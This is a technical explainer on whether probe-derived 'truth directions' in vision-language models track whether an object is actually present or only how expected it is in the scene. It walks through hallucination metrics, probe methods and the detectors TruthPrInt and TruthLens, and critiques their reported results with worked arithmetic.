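# Whether truth directions track what an image contains or what is statistically expected in it

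## What is a truth direction, and what would it mean for one to track presence?

A truth direction is a direction in a neural network's internal vector space along which true and false content separate. Researchers have looked for such directions in text-only language models and, more recently, in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. In vision-language models, the question is usually whether an object the model mentions is in the image. Researchers record the model's internal vectors while it describes photographs, label each mentioned object as present or absent, and fit a small classifier to distinguish the two groups.

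A classifier that separates objects in an image from objects the model invented may be relying on whether each object is present. It may instead be relying on how well the object fits the scene, how often it appears in training data, or how confidently the model names it. Any of these differences could be enough to produce a good score. To tell which one a direction tracks, we need to know where the vectors come from and how researchers decide that an object is invented.

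### How a model writes a caption

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model, turns a photograph into input for its language model. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP, an image encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, turns each patch into a vector. A small adapter network then converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The resulting 576 visual tokens come before the tokens of the user's text, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Newer models use different adapter designs but keep the order of encoder, adapter and language model, according to *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues,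 2026).

The language model is a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds one vector for every token. That vector is a hidden state, typically several thousand numbers long. Write $h_i^l$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. Each layer makes two additions to what the previous layer left:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which lets a token draw information from earlier tokens, including visual tokens. The term $f$ comes from a feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

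The next word depends on the hidden state at the last position, since attention has given that position access to everything earlier. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) puts it in a short refresher, this is the only state from which the model can produce the next token. The model stores one weight vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary, and *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gives the last step as

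$$z_t = u_t \cdot h, \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the caption is complete. No step checks the caption's nouns against the image. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", the probability of "fork" combines the influence of the visual tokens with that of the preceding words.

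The visual tokens do contribute. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, with an average vector. LLaVA 1.5 then left the object out of its description in 72% of the cases where it had previously named it. But they first had to discard every image in which the model still identified the object after they masked it with noise, because models sometimes supply an object from context alone.

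### Counting invented objects

An object hallucination is a mention or affirmation of an object that is not in the image. In an example from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, a captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", and there was no bench. Their metric, CHAIR, automates the judgement for the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. The procedure splits a caption into words, puts each in the singular and maps synonyms to categories, so that "player" counts as a person. Compounds need special care, or every "hot dog" would count as a dog. It then looks for each object in two records, the outlined objects and the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. An object that appears in neither counts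 as hallucinated. Two rates follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The caption with the bench names three objects and invents one, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3.

Rohrbach and colleagues needed both records because each is incomplete. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call both "table" in captions. People writing captions also leave out much of what they see. Using either record alone made the hallucination rate too high. A CHAIR label therefore reflects what annotators chose to outline or mention as well as what the photograph shows, which matters when researchers use such labels to train a classifier.

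CHAIR is also sensitive to the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", and its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ went from 10.5% to 18.8%. They proposed a benchmark of yes/no questions instead, called POPE. It takes 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each and pairs every image with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three of the questions name objects that are present. The other three name absent objects, which the builders choose in one of three ways:

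- at random
- by frequency, taking the objects most common in the whole dataset
- by co-occurrence, taking the objects that most often accompany what is in the picture (the "adversarial" setting)

*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version, with 27,000 questions made the same way from three image collections.

Accuracy depends a lot on how the absent objects are chosen. InstructBLIP, the best model in the 2023 comparison, answered 88.7% of questions correctly when the absent objects were random, 81.4% when they were frequent objects, and 74.4% when they were objects that often co-occur with those in the image. The objects that models invented in captions were also mostly things that might well have been there. For four models, the ten most frequent COCO objects made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects.

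### From hidden states to a direction

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. A linear probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ a vector of the same length and $b$ a constant. If $s$ is above zero, the probe predicts "real", otherwise "invented". The vector $w$ is the direction. Moving a hidden state along $w$ changes the score, and moving it at right angles to $w$ leaves the score alone. Behind the method stands a hypothesis, which *Line of Sight* (2025) tests in a vision-language model, that networks store concepts as one-dimensional directions of this kind.

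Logistic regression chooses $w$ so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the false examples from that of the true ones, $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that in text-only models this difference of means classifies about as well as logistic regression, and that editing the hidden states along it changes the output more. In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) use the term "truthful direction" for vision-language models.

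Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient when only a small share of mentions is false. But because it averages over pairs, a few badly ranked pairs hardly change it.

The direction $w$ does not necessarily point at truth, because the fitting procedure finds whatever separates the hidden states by label. In Marks and Tegmark's text data, the truth of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" correlated at 0.85 with the probability a language model assigned to the text. When the statements included "not", the correlation was −0.63. A probe fitted only on the statements without "not" could therefore classify them well by tracking how probable the text is.

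Truth and presence also differ slightly. An object named in a caption is nearly always described as present, so the mention is true exactly when the object is there. But the answer to a yes/no question can be true when the object is absent. If an image contains no dog, "no" is the true answer to "Is there a dog?" A direction that tracks presence should give this item a low score, while one that tracks the truth of the answer should give it a high score.

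### What the score might follow

Let $P$ be +1 if the object is in the image and −1 if it is not. Let $E$, the expectation, be how probable the object is given the scene, the other objects and the preceding text, leaving aside the image evidence for the object itself. The co-occurrence prior is the part of $E$ that a model learned from how often objects appear together in training data. A direction tracks presence if, among items with the same $E$, the score is systematically higher where the object is present. It tracks expectation if, among items with the same $P$, the score rises with $E$. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides an image into the region that holds the object and the context around it, and argues that the context tends to outweigh the evidence in the region when that evidence is weak.

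Familiarity is how often an object, entity or wording appeared in the model's training data. It overlaps with expectation but differs from it, since a chair is a familiar object but would be unexpected on a glacier. Researchers can isolate familiarity by comparing objects that are equally present and equally expected but differ in how often they appeared in training.

Confidence, meaning either the probability the model gives its own output or the certainty it states, is harder to classify because the other factors influence it. A clear view of a dog raises the probability of the word "dog", and so does a leash. A score that follows confidence may therefore indirectly reflect real evidence from the image. If the score still distinguishes present from absent objects when the model names both with equal probability, it contains information that the output probability does not.

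The remaining issue is how the training labels are made. A probe learns to predict those labels, so it can also learn their systematic errors. Suppose two photographs each contain a coffee table, but an annotator wrote "table" for only one of them. The labeler then counts a mention of the table as correct for that photograph and as a hallucination for the other. If the probe's score reliably follows these labels rather than the presence of a table, the direction has picked up something about what annotators mention.

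Nothing forces a choice of exactly one of these. To a first approximation the score could be a weighted sum,

$$s = \alpha P + \beta E + \gamma F + \delta C + \lambda L + \varepsilon$$

with $F$ for familiarity, $C$ for confidence, $L$ for the labeler's habits and $\varepsilon$ for noise. The straight sum is a simplification, but it turns an all-or-nothing dispute into a question about the size of the weights. It would be surprising if all but one of them were zero.

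### Why a high average cannot decide

An item is congruent if the object is expected and present, or unexpected and absent, and incongruent otherwise. Suppose a hypothetical test has 1,000 items, of which half have the object present and 90% are congruent. We can compare a score that depends only on expectation, $s = E$, with one that also depends on presence, $s = P + 2E$, where $E$ is +1 for expected objects and −1 for unexpected ones.

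| Item | Number | $s = E$ | $s = P + 2E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, expected | 450 | +1 | +3 |
| Absent, expected | 50 | +1 | +1 |
| Present, unexpected | 50 | −1 | −1 |
| Absent, unexpected | 450 | −1 | −3 |

With the threshold at zero, the expectation-only score classifies 900 of 1,000 items correctly and gets all 100 incongruent items wrong. Its AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Anyone who saw only these overall figures would call it a good detector of presence.

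The mixed score has the same 90% accuracy, with 0% on the incongruent items, but its AUROC is 0.99. The only pairs it ranks wrongly are those that set a present, unexpected object against an absent, expected one, and these are 1% of all pairs. A score can therefore have a nearly perfect AUROC and still misclassify every incongruent item. The 0% accuracy doesn't show that presence has no effect on the score, because among the expected items alone, the score ranks every present object above every absent one. Detecting the weight on presence requires comparing items that are equally expected.

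The share of congruent items depends on how the test was built. In POPE, absent objects picked at random will mostly be unusual for their scene, so expectation is a good guide to whether they are present. It is a poor guide when the absent objects are picked because they often co-occur with objects in the image. Unselected photographs seem to be mostly congruent, at least on a related task. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) examined a set of photographs with questions about which of two objects is nearer to the camera. The object lower in the frame was nearer in 85% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 95% to 98% of the questions correctly, and between 60% and 82% of their errors were on the other 15% of photographs.

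ORIC took 50 questions from POPE about whether an object is present in an image, kept the images and correct answers, and swapped the objects asked about for ones that clashed with the scene. The F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of four models, including GPT-5, fell from at least 96 to between 58 and 61. On the full ORIC benchmark of 2,000 such questions, the best of 18 models scored 79.6. Context probably does not explain the whole drop, because out-of-place objects may also be harder to see, and the full benchmark draws its present objects from the smaller ones in each image.

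GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none. A hallucination detector that tracks what is expected in a scene would accept the ball and flag another model's correct mention of the train. It would fail in unusual scenes, where the model is most likely to be wrong and a check is most useful.

### Decodable, read, used

"The model has a truth direction" can mean three things, each stronger than the last. Presence may be decodable, so that some simple classifier could recover it from the hidden states with expectation held fixed. A particular probe may read presence, so that the score along this $w$, fitted on these labels, changes with it. The model may also use presence, so that changing this information in its hidden states changes what it writes. Presence can be decodable along one direction even when a probe fitted on congruent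 data has settled on another. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that classification results concern readout, and that a claim about the effect of changing the feature is stronger.

How well a probe decodes information from a layer may not show whether the network uses that information there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes and then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another to see what it causes. They copied the state for one shape in a two-shape picture to the same place in a picture containing only that shape. In the middle layers this changed the network's count from one to two, although a probe could recover little about the count from such states. In the last layers a probe recovered the count with over 90%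 accuracy, but copying the states had no effect. The network was small and they patched only 20 pairs of images, but *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model. A conversation partner's expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8, where it had no effect on the output, and began to affect the output only near layer 36.

Vision-language models show the same gap between the information an image supplies and the answer the model gives. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which the number of some feature differs from the familiar number. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered with the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer had assigned the true number more than 50% probability.

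A model can misjudge a scene even when its hidden states carry the relevant spatial information. For a construction-safety study, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) made 355 pairs of pictures in which the same worker stands near an excavator or well away from it. Two open models judged whether each scene was hazardous. Probes recovered near versus far from the models' hidden states with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91, and the models' hazard scores were higher for the near picture in 79% and 73% of pairs. Yet the models flagged 74% and 100% of the safe scenes as hazardous.

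Zhou writes the hazard score as $S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$, where $r$ is 0 for far and 1 for near, $b$ is the average score of the far scenes, and $\Delta$ is how much the score shifts when the worker is near. If $b$ is well above zero, the model labels scenes with a distant worker hazardous, however accurately $\Delta$ reflects the distance. Much of $b$ came from a worker and an excavator simply appearing together, since removing the worker lowered one model's hazard rate to 11%. When Zhou made that model's decision depend on its own encoding of near and far, the share of safe scenes it correctly labeled safe rose from 36% to 58%, and the share of real hazards it caught did not fall.

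## How are truth directions found in vision-language models, and how good are they?

As a vision-language model writes a caption, TruthPrInt (Duan et al.) uses a small network to estimate, from the model's hidden states, the probability that the next object in the caption is not in the image. When that probability is high, a decoding procedure backs up and tries other words. What the network can learn depends largely on how its training examples were obtained.

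### From captions to labelled states

Duan and colleagues prompted three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, to describe the pictures in CC-Sbu-Align, a set of 3,439 web images, each with a detailed description. For every noun in the captions, they saved the layer-16 hidden state at the token just before the one that completes the noun. In the caption "a table with a cup", the state for "cup" is the one at the second "a". They labelled a state "truthful" if the object appeared in the image's reference description and "hallucinated" if it did not. For MiniGPT-4, they collected 2,716 states of each kind.

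The rule doesn't use the image, so an object in plain view counts as hallucinated when the description omits it. An early version of MiniGPT-4 wrote the descriptions, ChatGPT corrected the language, and people checked the results and kept about 3,500 of 5,000 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *MiniGPT-4*). Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on these image-description pairs. For this model, "hallucinated" therefore means that the finished version, shown an image from its own training set, named something missing from the earlier version's edited description. The fine-tuning was brief (400 steps of 12 pairs, or about 1.4 passes through the data), so outright memorisation is unlikely, but the labels fall far short of a human check of what is in the picture.

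The detector is a three-layer network that reduces the 4,096 numbers of a hidden state to 128, then 64, then a single score, setting negative intermediate values to zero. Strictly speaking, it is not a direction. Each of the 128 sums in the first layer has its own direction $w$, as in $w \cdot h$, but the later layers can combine these sums differently in different regions of the space, so there is no single $w$ to compare with, say, a direction fitted to expectation. Duan and colleagues use "truthful direction" to mean roughly whichever way lowers the network's score. The network has about 530,000 adjustable numbers and was trained on about 4,300 hidden states.

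### What a likelihood ratio of 20 amounts to

By ordinary accuracy the detector is mediocre. When Duan and colleagues flagged the half of the states with the highest scores, more than 20% of the classifications were wrong. That is a serious problem in real captions, where only about 10% of MiniGPT-4's object mentions are hallucinated. They therefore looked at a much stricter threshold, one that only 1% of truthful states exceed, and measured the likelihood ratio for positive results:

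$$\text{LR+} = \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \approx 20$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.01, the true-positive rate is about $20 \times 0.01 = 0.20$. The detector catches one hallucination in five. The precision, meaning the share of flagged mentions that really are hallucinated, follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 0.69$$

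The table below compares the two thresholds for 1,000 object mentions, 100 of which are hallucinated. The first row assumes an error rate of exactly 20%, which is slightly generous.

| Threshold | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the top half of a balanced set | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| 1% false-positive rate | 20 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 69% |

An alarm at the strict threshold is therefore informative, but the lack of one lowers the risk of hallucination only from 10% to 8.2%, since 80 of the 971 unflagged mentions are still hallucinated.

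The figure of 20 is also uncertain. Duan and colleagues held out a fifth of the states for validation, which for MiniGPT-4 includes about 543 truthful ones. If the ratio comes from that fifth, the 1% threshold rests on about five false alarms. Another sample could easily have produced three or eight, which would put the precision anywhere from 60% to 80%. They also used the validation states to choose the best version of the network, which tends to inflate the result.

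### Carrying the detector to another model

A detector trained on one model's hidden states works poorly on another's. To get around this, Duan and colleagues devised ComnHallu, which maps both sets of states into a common space of 64 dimensions. It starts by subtracting the average state from each set and scaling every state to length one. Let $S$ be the matrix whose $N$ rows are states from the new model, and $T$ the corresponding matrix for the model that supplied the training data. The method then finds the directions in which the new model's states vary most, by decomposing their covariance:

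$$\Sigma_S = \frac{S^\top S}{N-1} = Q_S\,\mathrm{diag}(\Lambda_S)\,Q_S^\top$$

The 64 columns of $Q_S$ with the largest eigenvalues form $K_S$, and the same procedure on $T$ gives $K_T$. A small matrix links the two:

$$M = K_S^\top K_T, \qquad \bar{h}_{\text{new}}^\top = h^\top K_S M, \qquad \bar{h}_{\text{train}}^\top = h^\top K_T$$

Each entry of $M$ is the cosine of the angle between one of the new model's directions and one of the training model's. Multiplying by $M$ converts the new states to the training model's coordinates, and the detector learns from the 64 resulting numbers. The procedure needs states from the new model but no labels for them.

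Detectors trained this way on MiniGPT-4 and CC-Sbu-Align kept a low false-alarm rate on LLaVA-1.5 and COCO photographs. Duan and colleagues conclude that different models share "generic truthful directions", which goes well beyond the evidence. ComnHallu picks its 64 directions by variance alone, and they argue that high-variance directions preserve the information about hallucination. But hidden states before nouns could vary mostly with the topic, the grammar or the position in the caption. The successful transfer does show that the shared space keeps some information that predicts hallucination. That information could reflect any regularity the two models share, such as the tendency of invented objects to come later in a caption and recur less often, which Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) document in *HaloProbe*.

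The three main models also all build on Llama-family language models, so some overlap in their internal coordinates would not be surprising. Transfer to a different family would be stronger evidence. Duan and colleagues did test two models that don't descend from Llama, Qwen2-VL and InternVL-2.5, but their formula cannot apply to Qwen2-VL as written. They report that its hidden states have 3,588 dimensions, while MiniGPT-4's have 4,096, and the product $K_S^\top K_T$ is undefined when these differ. They say the projection to 64 dimensions handles the mismatch but do not give the modified formula.

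### Rewriting the sentence

The decoding procedure is based on the idea that the mistake may come before the invented object. In Duan and colleagues' example, a picture shows only a dog, and a model writes that the dog is "running to the house". Once the model has written "to", it has to name a destination. So when the detector flags a noun, the procedure goes back to the token in the sentence where the model's top candidate had the lowest probability, replaces it with the next-ranked candidate, and rewrites the rest of the sentence. It can do this up to five times. If the detector still flags nouns, the procedure returns to the attempt with the fewest flags and replaces the flagged noun itself with the model's second choice.

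Backtracking to low-confidence words made sense to Duan and colleagues because, they write, such words frequently precede hallucinated objects. Their evidence is a measurement over 500 samples. For each object, they took the lowest confidence among the tokens that precede it in the sentence, and averaged:

| Model | Before hallucinated objects | Before truthful objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
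| MiniGPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.29 | 0.22 | +0.07 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | +0.09 |

These numbers show the opposite. In all three models, the least confident word before an invented object was on average more confident than the one before a real object. The supplement that Duan and colleagues published with the conference version gives the same values and the same interpretation. Someone may have swapped the columns. If the values are right, invented objects tend to follow text that the model generated more confidently, as one would expect if it were completing a stock phrase. Backtracking could still help, because the runner-up to a low-confidence word is a plausible alternative.

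### Fewer inventions, and fewer objects

Duan and colleagues tested the whole system three times on sets of 500 COCO images, using a detector trained on MiniGPT-4. The table, in which lower scores are better, compares the system with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with Nullu, a rival method that edits a model to move it away from a "hallucination subspace".

| Model | $\text{CHAIR}_s$: greedy / Nullu / TruthPrInt | $\text{CHAIR}_i$: greedy / Nullu / TruthPrInt |
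|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.5 / 21.4 / 16.9 | 11.7 / 9.0 / 7.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6 / 15.2 / 10.3 | 6.1 / 5.3 / 3.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.6 / 15.6 / 11.1 | 8.6 / 5.8 / 5.3 |

The share of captions with an invented object ($\text{CHAIR}_s$) fell by about half, and the captions also overlapped more with human-written ones. On the two models outside the Llama family, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ dropped from 12.0 to 6.2 and from 13.2 to 3.2. The paper mainly compares these gains with those of HALC, another decoding method. Its text gives a lead of 12 to 14 points of $\text{CHAIR}_s$ over HALC, but the reported values give only 7.6 to 10.5. The lead over Nullu is smaller, at 4.5 to 4.9 points.

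The detector's strict operating point cannot fully explain these gains. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ fell by 36% to 39%, which is more than the detector could achieve by deleting the 20% of hallucinations it catches. Rewriting a sentence may also remove other hallucinations. The threshold is probably looser too. Duan and colleagues give 0.4 as the default, and a network trained on equal numbers of both classes would normally flag far more than 1% of real objects at that threshold.

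If so, the captions should also lose real objects, and the results on "offline POPE" indicate that they do. This variant of POPE asks the model nothing. It counts an object as a "yes" if the model's caption mentions it. Duan and colleagues report precision $P$ and a combined score $F_\beta$ with $\beta = 0.1$, which gives recall $R$ very little weight. They leave out recall itself, but the standard definition of $F_\beta$ can be solved for it:

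$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{0.01\,F_\beta P}{1.01\,P - F_\beta}$$

TruthPrInt's captions leave out more than a quarter of the real objects that greedy decoding would have mentioned. For MiniGPT-4, greedy decoding has a precision of 90.13 and an $F_\beta$ of 88.86, which imply a recall of about 37%. TruthPrInt's scores are 92.28 and 90.03, which imply a recall of about 26%. Recall falls from 43% to 32% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 41% to 29% for mPLUG-Owl2. This is hard to reconcile with Duan and colleagues' observation that TruthPrInt generates about as many objects as other methods, unless its captions mention more objects that the questions don't cover.

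The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of how selective the system is. Among absent objects that often co-occur with what is in the picture, the share mentioned in MiniGPT-4's captions fell from 6.1% to 3.4%, a drop of 44%. Mentions of present objects fell by 29%. In the other two models, mentions of these absent objects fell by 44% and 49%, while mentions of present objects fell by 26% and 29% respectively. The system therefore removes absent objects at only about 1.6 times the rate of present ones, far below a ratio of 20.

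Mentions of randomly chosen absent objects fell by a similar amount, 44% to 55%. If the system mainly suppressed objects that don't fit the scene, it should have removed a much larger share of these mentions than of the co-occurring ones. This is weak evidence against a pure expectation account, and the percentages are unstable because captions mention so few randomly chosen absent objects.

Duan and colleagues varied the threshold, the layer and the number of retries, but they did not test a detector that flags nouns at random at the same rate. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the detector and how much from rewriting sentences and naming fewer things. The layer experiment is also hard to interpret. On MiniGPT-4, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ was 24.2 with a detector at layer 12, 10.4 at layer 14, 15.4 at layer 16 and 10.0 at layer 18. The default layer, 16, did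 worse than layers 14 and 18. With a fixed threshold of 0.4, detectors at different layers may just flag different numbers of nouns.

The detector barely improved answers to direct questions. On the original POPE, with MiniGPT-4, the precision of "yes" answers rose from 58.97 to 59.09 for co-occurring objects and from 67.65 to 68.23 for randomly chosen ones. The detector acts only on nouns, so it does not act on the "yes" or "no" that decides the answer. The test mostly shows that the gains in captioning do not carry over to answering questions, and it is little evidence that the detector fails specifically when an absent object is expected.

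### One score for every candidate word

Because the detector takes the state before the noun, it cannot check a named object against the image. Suppose a model has written "a plate with a", that "fork" and "knife" are both likely next words, and that the picture contains only a fork. The detector produces one score for this position, and the score is the same whichever word comes next. (Nouns of several tokens are a partial exception, since the state then follows the first part of the name.)

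This matters less under greedy decoding, because the final hidden state at that position determines the top candidate, so a middle-layer state can carry evidence about that particular object. But when the score is high, the procedure replaces the top candidate with the second one without scoring it, so it doesn't check whether the replacement is in the picture.

Duan and colleagues chose this position so that the software could intervene before the model generates a word, and so that the detector would learn general patterns of where hallucinations occur instead of recognising particular hallucinated words. As a result, the score may reflect the risk of hallucination at this point in the caption more than whether a given object is present. The risk might be high, for instance, because the model has already described everything obvious.

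### TruthLens: training a model to output the score

Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TruthLens*, began with a method that yields an actual direction. They had three vision-language models caption 5,000 COCO images, then applied linear discriminant analysis to the last-layer hidden states for real and hallucinated objects. This technique finds the line along which two groups' averages lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. The resulting direction separated the groups clearly on held-out examples, and did so much better than the probability the model gave to the object word. When they repeated the analysis at every layer, the separation grew most in the middle of the network and then levelled off.

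Wu and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a truthfulness signal that the output layer largely loses. To support this, they took the difference $v$ between the average real and average hallucinated state and measured how strongly the output matrix $W$ responds to it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert Wv\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert_F\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The ratios were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.015, which they consider very small. But the expected ratio for a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. The output layer thus responds to the truthfulness direction about as strongly as to a random one, or somewhat more. The gap between the two detection scores does not show a loss either, because it compares a classifier fitted to labels with a single unfitted probability. A classifier trained on the full set of output values would be the fair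 comparison.

Their remedy is to train the model to report the signal itself. They picked a special token that the model practically never writes, such as the marker for unknown text, and defined the score of an object $o$ as

$$S = \log \pi(z \mid X, I, y_{<o}) - c$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the special token $z$, given the prompt $X$, the image $I$ and the caption before the object, and $c = -28$ is a constant. Training minimises $(\beta S - r)^2$, where $\beta = 0.1$ and $r$ is 1 for real objects and 0 for hallucinated ones. The log-probability of the special token should therefore approach −18 before a real object and −28 before a hallucinated one. These probabilities (about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 1.4 trillion) are too small to affect the caption. A second term in the training objective penalises changes from the model's original behaviour.

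For training, Wu and colleagues sampled eight captions for each of 4,000 COCO images and labelled the objects mentioned by checking them against the image annotations, as CHAIR does. As in TruthPrInt, the score comes from the step before the object word, so all candidate words at that step get the same score.

The table gives the AUROC on COCO, which has 80 object categories, and on Objects365, which has 365. The rival in each case is the best of six methods that use a model's internal signals or output probabilities without training on labels.

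| Model | TruthLens, COCO | Best rival, COCO | TruthLens, Objects365 | Best rival, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.906 | 0.837 | 0.779 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.704 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.931 | 0.784 | 0.802 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.915 | 0.741 | 0.715 | 0.651 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.930 | 0.769 | 0.821 | 0.726 |

These detection results are the better of the two methods', and performance on 13 general benchmarks is almost unchanged. However, it is unclear how much of the score depends on the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, a word's position in the caption alone gives an AUROC of 0.834. The best untrained rival scores only slightly higher. TruthLens reaches 0.906, but it was trained on labelled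 examples and could have learned position from them.

Wu and colleagues argue that the transfer to Objects365 points to "intrinsic truthfulness-related signals rather than dataset-specific object statistics". AUROC falls by 0.11 to 0.20 in the transfer, but the untrained methods also do worse on Objects365, so not all of the drop is a failure to generalise. However, a detector that relied on what is statistically expected would transfer too, because both datasets consist of everyday photographs. In both, tables go with chairs, and hallucinated objects come late in captions.

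It is also unclear whether TruthLens exposes an existing signal or creates one. Before fine-tuning, the special token's probability gave an AUROC of 0.348 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, below chance. Fine-tuning adjusts weights inside the network, so it can change both the hidden states and how the output layer uses them. The discriminant analysis of the original models is better evidence for an existing signal, though it uses the same labels and also doesn't control for context.

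CLEVR is a harder case because its computer-generated scenes show simple shapes in random colours and positions, so context gives little help. Wu and colleagues trained the score on CLEVR questions and tested whether it could identify wrong answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC was only 0.633, against 0.906 on COCO. They attribute this to the model's poor ability at the task, which it gets right just 43% of the time. That is plausible, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers 98% of the questions correctly, reached 0.921. But the ordinary probability of Qwen's answer already gave 0.887 on CLEVR, so training added only about 0.03, compared with 0.28 on COCO. Much of what training adds on COCO may therefore be specific to captions of ordinary scenes, although answering questions and writing captions differ in other ways too.

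Wu and colleagues also marked the suspicious words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and asked the model to revise them. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ fell from 14.8 to 12.2 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 49.4 to 43.8. These reductions are much smaller than TruthPrInt's, but the captions kept nearly all their real objects, with recall falling only from 76.7% to 76.3%.

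## How well can hallucinations be predicted without looking at the image?

A predictor that never sees the image can still predict hallucinations from the caption. The other objects mentioned make some objects more plausible than others, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late in the caption. Hidden states carry information about the earlier words and probably about position, so a probe could score well by picking up either cue. The better these cues predict hallucinations by themselves, the more of the probe's score they could explain.

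### Are expected objects the suspicious ones?

Models mostly invent objects that fit the scene, so it is tempting to conclude that a mention of a fitting object is more likely to be false. But fitting objects are also usually there. Suppose that expected objects are present 60% of the time and unexpected ones 5% of the time. A model mentions 80% of the objects that are present, 10% of the absent objects that are expected, and 0.5% of the absent objects that are not. For 1,000 candidate objects of each kind, this gives:

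| Candidates | Present objects mentioned | Absent objects mentioned | False share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 480 | 40 | 7.7% |
| Unexpected, invented at a rate of 0.5% | 40 | 4.75 | 10.6% |
| Unexpected, invented at a rate of 0.1% | 40 | 0.95 | 2.3% |

At the 0.5% rate, the model is 20 times as likely to mention an absent object if it is expected, and yet its mentions of unexpected objects are false more often. At 0.1% the order reverses. The odds that a mention is false are

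$$\frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{mentioned})}{P(\text{present} \mid \text{mentioned})} = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $p$ is how often such objects are present, $m_1$ is the rate at which the model mentions present ones, and $m_0$ is the rate at which it mentions absent ones. In this example, expected and unexpected mentions are equally reliable when the model invents unexpected objects at a rate of about 0.35%. A probe trained on a model above that rate would learn that expected objects tend to be real, and a probe trained on a model below it would learn the opposite. The sign of the confound therefore depends on the model, and a researcher who checks only whether a "truthful" score rises with expectation could miss a direction along which it falls.

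Expectation is also a weak cue among mentioned objects. With ten unexpected candidates for every expected one, whether a mentioned object is expected gives an AUROC of only 0.54 at the 0.5% rate and 0.63 at the 0.1% rate, even when used in the right direction. Expectation reached 0.90 in the hypothetical 1,000-item test described earlier because nine in ten of those items were congruent. In a caption, however, the model has already left out nearly all the absent objects that don't fit. A finer measure of expectation than yes or no would probably do better.

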